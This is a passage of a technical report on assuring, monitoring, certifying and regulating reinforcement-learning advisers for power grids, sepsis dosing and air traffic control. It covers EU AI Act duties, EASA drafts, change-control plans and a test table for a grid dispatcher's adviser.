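Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written once is inadequate for a system that changes its own surroundings. For instance, doctors may examine patients differently once they expect a recommendation, which would invalidate the safety case's assumptions about doctors. The organisation deploying the system therefore has to keep collecting evidence.

To detect unfamiliar conditions, the software should check every input against the operating domain before showing advice. If the dispatcher's system is approved for winds below 90 km/h and the wind reaches 95 km/h, the screen should withdraw the recommendation and show the standing procedure. Slow changes are harder to notice because each reading can be normal while the mix of readings shifts. Tracking how often the policy chooses each action helps reveal them. If the policy recommended opening a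 breaker in 10% of cases during testing, 200 recommendations a month should include about 20. Chance alone would rarely take the figure outside 12 to 28, so a month with 40 needs investigating. Zhao recommends deciding in advance how the system responds to uncertainty, for example by deferring to a person, asking for more information or offering fewer actions.

**The log should hold enough to reconstruct a decision.** The dispatcher's explanation requirement already covers the inputs, what the screen showed and the dispatcher's choice. An investigator also needs the time of each input, the exact version of the policy and shield, the action values and anything the shield blocked. The log must record what was done as well as what was ordered, since a nurse may give a drug an hour after the doctor prescribes it. Engineers can test the log by replaying a few random entries each month. If the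 saved version of the policy does not reproduce the saved recommendation, the log is missing something.

Monitoring should include how often operators override the system's recommendations. A fall in overrides from 20% to 5% could mean that the advice has improved or that operators have stopped checking it. To tell the difference, independent reviewers should judge a random sample of accepted recommendations along with the rejected ones. Basu and colleagues add that staff may learn to enter data in ways that produce the recommendation they want, which an override count would not show. They suggest random audits to catch this.

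Operators lose the skills they need to take over from the system if they do not use them. Grid dispatchers could work some shifts without the system and practise handling sudden failures in a simulator, where trainers measure how long they take to regain control. If a dispatcher takes six minutes but has only three, the company has to change the training or stop counting the dispatcher as a safeguard.

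Every retrained policy should be treated as a new system, because retraining can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for it. The new training data may also reflect the old policy's advice. If doctors followed that advice, the records will contain many of the doses it recommended and few alternatives, which makes the old policy's mistakes harder to discover.

Frequent retraining therefore takes a lot of testing to justify. The traffic controller's six-weekly schedule produces about nine policies a year. Each policy needs about 3,000 collision-free runs to support a collision probability below 0.001, which adds up to 27,000 runs a year. A team can reuse evidence about an unchanged shield, but it cannot simply reuse evidence about the policy's own choices. It can run the new policy in shadow mode beside the old one and have experts review the cases where the two policies choose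 different actions. It should also keep the old version ready so that it can switch back within minutes.

### What users asked for in a long-running system

Most RL in healthcare is still far from routine use, as Zhao observes, so there is little experience of what clinicians want from it after several years of use. MovieLens, a film recommender that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997, has a more complete record. It uses repeated supervised learning rather than RL, and its bad recommendations do little harm, but Gilbert and colleagues' Reward Report on its history up to 2015 shows how users responded to limits, fallbacks and explanations.

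The main limit kept the system from recommending films to users it had too little data on. From 2003, new users had to rate at least 15 films first. This took an average of 6.8 minutes, and 12.6% never finished. In 2014, the researchers replaced the requirement with a quick choice between groups of films. A safety limit on a dosing system could fail in the same way if it required so much data entry that busy nurses stopped using the system or typed in guesses.

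The fallbacks gave users control. They could search by year or genre when the recommendations were poor, and from 2014 they could choose between recommendation methods, including one with no personalisation. Users then asked on the forum for an explanation of the options they had to choose between, and the researchers answered them directly. In an earlier survey, the most common request was for half-star ratings, which let people tell the system more precisely what they thought.

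Grid operators may well want similar control, as the assessment of GridOptions suggested. The comparison with MovieLens is limited, because a dispatcher facing an overload cannot ignore the system without consequences the way a film viewer can. A grid company should therefore ask its dispatchers during simulator trials what they need, and again after their first few months of handling real alarms.

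## Check the legal and certification requirements

A grid company with a tested policy, a shield and a safety case must still check whether it can legally use the system. That depends more on what the system controls than on how it learned. In the EU, different rules apply to the same RL algorithm in a control room, a hospital and an air traffic centre, and lawmakers changed several of those rules in July 2026.

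### Which EU rules apply, and from when

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, listed as in force on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it does a job listed in Annex III of the Act, such as protecting the electricity supply, or because it is part of a product covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I. The laws in Section A of Annex I apply alongside the Act's duties, while those in Section B mostly apply instead of them.

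The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Route into the Act | Where its duties come from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatcher's adviser | Annex III, critical infrastructure | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
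| Sepsis dosing policy | Annex I, Section A, medical devices | The AI Act and medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Annex I, Section B, machinery (moved from Section A in 2026) | Machinery law, after the Commission adds AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Air traffic adviser | Annex I, Section B, civil aviation | Aviation rules that are still in draft | None yet |

The first and third rows apply only if the RL system is a "safety component". The 2026 amendment excludes software used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that tunes a boiler for fuel economy may therefore fall outside the definition if the boiler has a mechanical cut-off, but would probably fall within it otherwise.

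Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment has no rule on whether retraining a policy changes the system's design. New weights with the same inputs and reward might not count as a change. A company that relies on the exemption has to decide this each time it retrains the policy.

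### What the AI Act requires of an explanation

The amendment left the articles below unchanged.

| Article | Main duty | What it requires of an explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, reduce and test for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Nothing directly | The thresholds, which the provider sets before testing |
| 13, instructions for use | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly | The instructions describe the system's ability to explain its output, "where applicable" | Whether the system must explain individual decisions |
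| 14, human oversight | Let people notice anomalies, override the system and stop it | Overseers can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the risk of over-reliance | How many errors they must catch, and how quickly |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Perform consistently and withstand faults | Nothing directly | Which measure of accuracy suits a policy |
| 86, right to an explanation | Explain certain decisions to the people affected | The deployer gives a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | How anyone checks that the account is faithful |

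Article 14 comes closest to requiring an actionable explanation, because it concerns what the overseer can do. A trial like the one for grid dispatchers would be good evidence of compliance, but the article doesn't require one. A provider could probably satisfy Article 13 with a thorough manual, without showing any reasons on the screen.

There is no set of correct doses against which to measure a dosing policy's accuracy, so its provider would have to choose other measures, such as the rate of hazardous doses or the average cost of the worst episodes, and declare them in the instructions.

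Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later decisions. The policy that kept moving nurse visits from the south to the north because it recorded more benefit there created this kind of feedback loop. The provision requires "appropriate" mitigation but doesn't specify any, so a developer would have to justify a remedy such as guaranteeing each district a minimum number of visits.

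The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. Customers in Eastfield therefore could not use it to learn why their power failed. A sepsis patient's family could not use it to challenge a dose if the system is high-risk only as a medical device. It could help someone whom an emergency triage system placed low in the queue. The article has applied since August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk under Annex III start to apply.

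An organisation that wants to be answerable to the people its policy affects will therefore often have to promise them an explanation itself.

### When a dosing policy changes

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in the highest risk class if those decisions may cause death. A policy that recommends vasopressor doses would probably be in that class. If so, an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance.

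Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" also requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment does not count as substantial. The provider of a policy that continues to learn can therefore describe the permitted changes in advance. The duty under device law to get the notified body's approval still applies, so the provider would need to address both requirements in the same assessment.

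The notified body also needs the right expertise. The European Parliament and Council created codes for the kinds of AI each body may assess, including one for systems that "learn from their environment". The list does not name RL. A policy trained in a simulator seems to fit the code for learning from an environment, but one trained offline on hospital records might fit the code for structured data instead. A manufacturer should confirm which code applies before choosing a notified body.

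US law has a more developed procedure. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts, shown here for a hypothetical dosing policy.

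| Part of the plan | Entry for the dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain twice a year on new records, with the same inputs, drugs, dose limits and reward |
| Modification protocol | Repeat the simulator and historical tests, run the new version in shadow mode, and release it only if it makes no more hazardous choices than the old one |
| Impact assessment | The new policy may learn from doses that the old one recommended, so reviewers examine cases where the two disagree |

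Adding a new drug would fall outside this plan. Moving the policy from intensive care to the emergency department would too, because a change plan has to keep the device within its intended use. If a retrained version failed the protocol, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

Such a plan suits scheduled retraining better than a policy that updates itself after every patient, because the manufacturer has to show in advance how it will validate each change, and no hospital could repeat a shadow-mode study that often. The plan also has to cover what doctors are told, because a doctor who has learned that the old version gives too much fluid may keep correcting for that fault after it has been fixed.

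An explanation can affect whether US medical device law applies. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. An opaque dosing policy that shows only a list of influential readings would probably not meet that condition.

### Aviation: a framework still in draft

The AI Act's detailed duties don't apply directly to an air traffic system. The Act instead obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it makes aviation rules, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting those rules. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, sorts systems by how authority is divided between people and AI:

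| Level | Division of authority | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information, with no link to a decision | Filtering radar data |
| 1 | The AI assists, and a person decides | Recommending a turn |
| 2 | The AI can decide or act under a person's oversight | Sending the turn to the aircraft unless the controller stops it |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Running a sector and alerting a remote supervisor if needed |

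EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with RL to follow later. The proposal therefore doesn't yet cover an RL system that only gives advice, even though that level of authority is in scope.

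AI assurance here means evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its stated operating domain. Engineers normally trace each behaviour of aviation software to a written requirement, but they can't do this for the weights of a neural network. EASA therefore requires the evidence to cover the data and the learning process as well. For RL, the evidence would also have to cover the simulator, as in AMLAS-RL.

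The proposal builds on an earlier concept paper, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking. That paper, which EASA published in March 2024, separates explanations for a system's users from those for engineers and investigators. Its objectives for users are close to the conditions for an actionable explanation. The applicant must identify which outputs need explaining and give explanations that help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate, with timing that suits the urgency of the situation. The applicant must also ensure that each explanation is valid, but the objectives don't set an acceptable error rate.

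None of this is binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation, but had not published it by 10 September. The rulemaking's terms of reference list the laws that EASA intends to amend, including those on air traffic management, ground equipment and controllers' licences, but don't specify what a controller would have to learn about an RL adviser or what evidence its developer would have to provide.

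In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper that adds RL, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and it took comments until 12 August. A blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ideas that could matter for RL. Developers could use "shadow operations" to gather evidence from service, much as a hospital would in shadow mode. A system shown to make operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but not for the most catastrophic kinds of failure.

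The second idea corrects a bias in certification, which has traditionally counted the harm a failure could cause but ignored the accidents a system prevents. But an RL developer would need convincing evidence of the benefit before receiving the lower assurance level, and simulator estimates may be too optimistic.

### Technical standards

Standards turn a law's general duties into methods that engineers can follow. Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to an officially listed "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one such standard, on providers' quality management, had appeared that month and that the others were still in development. Providers can therefore follow a harmonised standard for quality management, but not yet for human oversight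 or robustness.

Older safety standards fit RL poorly:

| Standard | Use | Position on RL |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in industry | Does not address RL, and advises against AI for correcting faults except at the lowest of four safety levels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Functional safety and AI | Can apply to RL, but offers guidance instead of requirements |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Can apply to RL, because it does not depend on the learning method |
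| DO-178C and ED-109A | Aircraft software and air traffic software | Assume that engineers can trace the software to requirements |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Planned first edition limited to supervised learning, with models that stop learning before release |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Covers the development process but not how a policy learns |

Testing alone can't make up for the missing methods. At the second of IEC 61508's four levels, a safety function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one machine, by the same calculation as for the delivery robot. Engineers of conventional systems avoid such tests by reasoning from the design. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*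 (2026) calls existing aviation software standards insufficient for AI because AI development starts from data instead of requirements.

The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* notes that current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

For now, the parts around the policy are usually easier to certify than the policy itself. Engineers can build a mechanical cut-off or a simple backup controller to existing standards and claim the required safety level for that part alone. This works only if the protection doesn't depend on the policy. A shield that takes its risk estimates from another neural network has the same certification problem as the policy it guards.

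### An adviser for air traffic controllers

Suppose a company wants to sell an RL system that recommends turns and climbs to the controller of one sector. The controller gives every instruction, so the system is at Level 1. An "accepted means of compliance" is a method that the regulator has approved in advance as sufficient to meet a requirement. The assessments below are judgements based on the rules and drafts available in 2026.

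| Requirement | Can the company meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Define the users, tasks and operating domain | Yes, in a written description that the authority can review |
| Assess how the adviser changes the safety of the service | Yes. EU air traffic law already requires such assessments, whatever the technology |
| Build the display, log and rule-based shield | Yes, using existing standards for air traffic software |
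| Detect unfamiliar traffic and falling performance | Mostly. The tools exist, but the company has to agree the alarm limits with the authority |
| Show that controllers catch bad advice without being overloaded | Partly. A simulator trial can measure this, but no rule sets a pass mark |
| Provide explanations in time for the controller to use them | Partly. The company can measure the timing, but has to justify its own limits |
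| Prove that the explanations are faithful | No accepted means of compliance |
| Prove that training covered the operating domain | No accepted means of compliance for RL |
| Prove that the policy stays safe over long sequences of actions | No accepted means of compliance |
| Retrain the policy after approval | No agreed shortcut, so the company should plan for a new assessment each time |

Only the requirements that concern the learned policy itself lack an accepted method. The company can still apply for certification. Until formal rules exist, EASA allows its concept paper to guide individual certification projects, and applicants can propose their own methods. But the company can't know beforehand whether EASA will accept its methods, so the project's cost and length are hard to predict.

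The company might be able to get around the gap by extracting a decision tree from the RL policy and using the tree to give the advice. The tree learns by copying recorded actions, which is supervised learning, so the company could argue that the tree falls within the scope of NPA 2025-07. EASA might reply that the recorded actions came from an RL policy and may contain its mistakes. The argument would be stronger if the company checked every branch with software and had controllers review the advice independently.

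A less ambitious product could avoid much of the problem. EASA suggests that a tool used by an aviation organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The company could use RL to propose new standard routes weeks ahead, and have specialists check each one with conventional methods before any aircraft flies it. A controller handling 20 aircraft does not have time to check a recommendation this way.

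## Combine the parts into one framework

The company selling the air traffic adviser has no accepted way to prove several things about its policy, so it has to assemble its own tests, limits and documents. Researchers have proposed frameworks to organise this work, but most cover only part of it. A comprehensive framework would have to make a system explainable, trustworthy and responsible. An explainable system needs an explanation requirement and tests of its explanations. A trustworthy system needs robustness, limits on the policy's actions, evaluation before release and a safety argument. Responsible use also requires monitoring in service, named people who answer for decisions, and a way for affected people to object.

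### Robustness, safety and generalisation

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) survey the algorithms under three headings in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. Under each heading, they consider what can go wrong with the agent's observations, its actions, the environment's response and the reward.

A robust policy does as well as possible in the worst case within a stated range of uncertainty:

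maximise over π the minimum over U in F of J(π, U)

Here J is the expected return of policy π, U is whatever is uncertain, such as a sensor reading or the grip of the road, and F is the range that U may take. If the delivery vehicle crosses the icy bridge slowly, the short road has an expected return of 14.3 − 108p, where p is the chance of a crash. At p = 0.01 that is 13.2, which beats the ring road's 11.1. If engineers know only that p lies between 0.005 and 0.05, the short road's worst case is 8.9, at p = 0.05, so a robust policy takes the ring road. If p is actually 0.01, this caution loses 2.1 points per trip. A wider range gives more protection but sacrifices more return, and Xu and colleagues call the choice of range an open problem.

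Safety means keeping a cost, separate from the reward, below a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The limit can apply to a whole trip or to every state, and to the finished policy only or to training as well. Xu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the limit. Crossing the bridge at full speed is tempting because, without a crash penalty, it earns slightly more than crawling but breaks the 2% limit on crashes. If no tempting policy existed, ordinary training would find a safe policy. An assessor could ask a developer which tempting policies they found.

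Generalisation means performing well in environments not used in training. New conditions may come from the same distribution as the training conditions or from a different one, and they may keep changing. Familiar conditions can also occur in new combinations. For example, a policy for controlling a power grid may have been trained on storms with every line working and on calm days with a line under repair, but never on a storm during repairs.

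The headings overlap. For example, a policy that is safe with accurate sensor readings may be unsafe when somebody tampers with them, so a collision rate measured with perfect sensors is incomplete evidence of safety.

A team that makes robustness or generalisation a requirement has to state a range. For example, a test can refute the claim that a policy tolerates readings up to 30 seconds late, but not the claim that it is simply "robust". According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA asks in its concept paper for measurable bounds on generalisation and for stable behaviour across the whole operating domain, including rare cases. No finite set of tests can establish this for a large range of inputs, which is another reason to put a shield around the policy. The range should also reflect plausible changes. Zhao warns that a mathematical worst case is falsely reassuring if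 it omits the change that actually occurs, and that a new policy causes some of the change by leading to states that the old one rarely reached.

Xu and colleagues assume that people have already settled their preferences and the setting, and they leave explainability, privacy, ethics and trust to their closing discussion of future research. This scope is sensible for a survey of algorithms, but a grid policy could meet the requirements under all three headings and still cut power to the same district every time.

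### What existing frameworks cover

Zhao's framework is the broadest recent one for RL, though it is written for healthcare. Its six steps are formulating the problem, checking what the records can show, estimating value, stress testing, running prospective studies, and monitoring. Researchers use an "evidence card" to report the highest step they have reached.

In the table, "yes" means a framework sets out what to do or record, and "partly" means it raises the matter or deals with some of it.

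| Contents | Xu and colleagues | Imrie and colleagues (AMLAS-RL) | Gilbert and colleagues (Reward Reports) | Leyli-abadi and colleagues (AI4REALNET) | Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirement | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tested explanations | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Constraints on actions | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Robustness and generalisation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
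| Evaluation before release | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Safety argument | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Responsibility | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Monitoring in service | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route for affected people to object | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The row for tested explanations is the emptiest. Zhao comes closest to filling it, warning that an explanation's plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful and calling for research on whether recommendations are interpretable and actionable. However, the evidence card has no entry for either. Only Gilbert and colleagues ask developers how people can contest a decision. They also suggest giving a defined group of affected people the power to demand an audit.

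Other recent work starts from hazards. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a framework for developing, validating and deploying RL components, because safety cases for them are hard to construct. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts an established method of hazard analysis. It divides a task into phases, systematically disturbs states and actions, and feeds the hazards it finds back into training. For a drone landing, an analyst would examine the approach and the touchdown separately. The paper reports that the method revealed possible losses that standard RL evaluations can miss.

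### How the parts depend on each other

Combining the best entry from each row would not be enough, because evidence about one part often assumes that another part stays the same.

| Change | Evidence that lapses |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the policy | Faithfulness tests, the trial with operators and all performance estimates |
| Developers redesign the screen | The trial with operators |
| A supplier replaces a sensor or forecast | Robustness tests and the shield's risk estimates |
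| The company cuts staff on each shift | Any claim about how many errors operators catch |

Suppose a trial shows that grid dispatchers catch recommendations that fail to account for a storm. After retraining, the policy accounts for storms but misjudges half-charged batteries. The earlier trial doesn't show whether the screen reveals this new fault, and nobody has tested that since.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes tracking intolerable hazards in a log. Each hazard has a row listing its preventive control, fallback, verification test, evidence and owner, along with the events that require a new check. For example, the row for a person walking in unexpectedly while a robot arm hands something over links that hazard to a requirement for detecting people, a protective distance and measured stopping times. A new camera, floor layout or policy could invalidate the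 evidence, and the hazard would then need to be checked again.

A safety argument also depends on monitoring. Suppose the grid adviser makes a harmful recommendation once in 1,000 decisions in winds up to its approved limit of 90 km/h, and once in 20 in stronger winds. If nobody checks the wind and 3% of decisions are made above the limit, the overall rate is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025. That is about two and a half times the rate in the safety case, even though every test result there is correct.

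Safeguards can share a weakness too. If the policy proposes a dangerous action once in 50 decisions, the shield misses one in 20 of those actions, and the dispatcher misses one in five of the actions that get past the shield, a dangerous action gets through once in 5,000 decisions. But suppose the shield fails only when the storm forecast is wrong, and the dispatcher relies on the same forecast. The dispatcher then catches none of the shield's misses, and the rate rises to one in 1,000. The company should either get a second source for the forecast or count the shield and the dispatcher as one safeguard for storms.

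Companies need records to handle complaints, because a company cannot give a customer a truthful reason for a decision it cannot reconstruct. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) measures a record by whether investigators can link a decision to sensor evidence, whether they can reconstruct the decision afterwards, and whether the record has gaps. These measures would suit other systems too.

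### Where requirements conflict

A framework should say in advance which requirement gives way, since a team under pressure will otherwise drop whichever is cheapest to drop.

The company should choose a neural network over a more readable decision tree only if the network is measurably safer. Halving the number of power cuts would justify the choice, but clearing overloads for €200 less would not if the number of power cuts stayed the same. A company that chooses the network can still explain its shield with the trees from *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

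Adaptation conflicts with certification because a policy that keeps learning soon differs from the one the assessor tested. It is safer to keep the policy fixed in service, train a copy, and release the copy only after repeating the tests whose results retraining has invalidated. Those tests should cover old conditions as well as new ones, since an agent can forget how to handle situations it no longer meets. If conditions change so much that the fixed policy becomes dangerous, operators should fall back on the standing procedure instead of rushing out a new version.

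Deciding what to disclose is harder. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which someone with full access to an agent's neural network computes small input changes that mislead the agent. They also describe an attack that finds such changes on a substitute network and then uses them against the real one, so secrecy only partly protects a policy. A grid company could publish the policy's goals, reward weights and limits, which residents need in order to object. It could show assessors the neural network and logs in confidence, and keep secret which districts currently depend on a single line. It should test the policy's robustness against attackers who know the policy.

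Saving operators' time should take priority over explaining more fully. An item belongs on the dispatcher's screen only if dispatchers make worse decisions without it, and the rest can go in the log. If the necessary items still take too long to read, the company has to raise the alarm earlier or stop relying on the dispatcher for that decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest saving time elsewhere through "hypervision", a single interface that gathers information from many screens and arranges it by task instead of by alarm.

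### The danger of a checklist

A framework general enough for both hospitals and power grids may become mere paperwork for companies. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that governance frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, are largely independent of how an algorithm works. A company could write a transparency policy and appoint a committee without changing its software.

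Leyli-abadi and colleagues try to avoid this by turning the questions in ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, into requirements for designers. That helps, but a company can still declare a requirement met if nobody has defined what would count as failing it.

The best reply is to specify what result would make each item fail. Imrie and colleagues' delivery robot missed its required success rate when it started near the obstacle, and no wording in a report could have turned that into a pass. "Dispatchers follow fewer wrong recommendations with the explanation than without it" can fail in the same way, unlike "dispatchers receive meaningful explanations."

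This reply works only if the company cannot choose an easy test. The company should set each threshold before seeing results and have someone other than the developers run the test. Zhao also recommends that researchers record the policies they rejected and the conditions under which the chosen one becomes unacceptable. If a test never reports a failure, its owner can deliberately introduce a fault, such as a policy trained to ignore storms, and see whether the test detects it.

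Some questions do not fit this form. One is whether Eastfield should bear more risk so that other customers pay less, which is a matter of values. A test can show only whether the company consulted the residents and whether a successful objection changed anything.

### A framework for the grid dispatcher's adviser

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) lists three violations that can set off cascading failures: overheated lines, voltages out of bounds, and isolated parts of the network. The shield's test below uses these violations. The thresholds are proposals, and a real company would set its own.

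| Item | Owner | Test | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirement | Control room manager | Dispatchers work through 20 past alarms using only the planned screen | The screen lacks a fact they needed in any alarm |
| Faithfulness | Independent test team | Change the stated reason, such as the battery's price, in 300 saved cases and rerun the policy | The policy contradicts the explanation in more than 15 cases |
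| Use by dispatchers | Training manager | Randomised simulator trial with and without the explanation | Dispatchers follow as many wrong recommendations as before, or miss more deadlines |
| Shield | Protection engineer | Simulate 10,000 faults | The shield allows an avoidable line overload, voltage violation or isolated area |
| Robustness | Independent test team | Delay readings by up to 30 seconds and add errors within the sensors' tolerance | The policy causes more power cuts than the standing procedure |
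| Generalisation | Independent test team | Combine conditions that never occurred together in training | The policy does worse than the standing procedure in any combination |
| Evaluation before release | Operations director | Three months in shadow mode, with each recommendation replayed in a power-flow model | One recommendation passes the shield but would have caused a power cut |
| Safety argument | Outside assessor | Trace every critical claim to its evidence | A claim rests on an earlier version, or two safeguards share an undeclared input |
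| Responsibility | Chief executive | Unannounced drill at night | Nobody with authority switches the adviser off within ten minutes |
| Monitoring | Duty engineer | Feed a wind speed of 95 km/h to a test copy | The recommendation stays on the screen |
| Records | Incident investigator | Reconstruct 20 random decisions each month | One has a gap or produces a different recommendation |
| Objections | Complaints officer outside operations | Audit every complaint each quarter | A customer gets no specific reason within 20 working days, or the company upholds a complaint and changes nothing |

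An owner should not be able to waive their own failing result. If the company wants to continue anyway, its board should give a written reason and an end date for the exception. When developers retrain the policy, they reopen the rows for faithfulness, use by dispatchers, robustness, generalisation, evaluation and the safety argument. The evidence for the shield remains valid if the shield's calculations do not use the policy's estimates.

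Other systems need different rows. For the boiler with a mechanical cut-off, engineers would test the cut-off, check that the load stays within the recorded range, and keep enough data to find out why a valve moved. A trial of on-screen explanations would be pointless because no operator chooses between valve settings.
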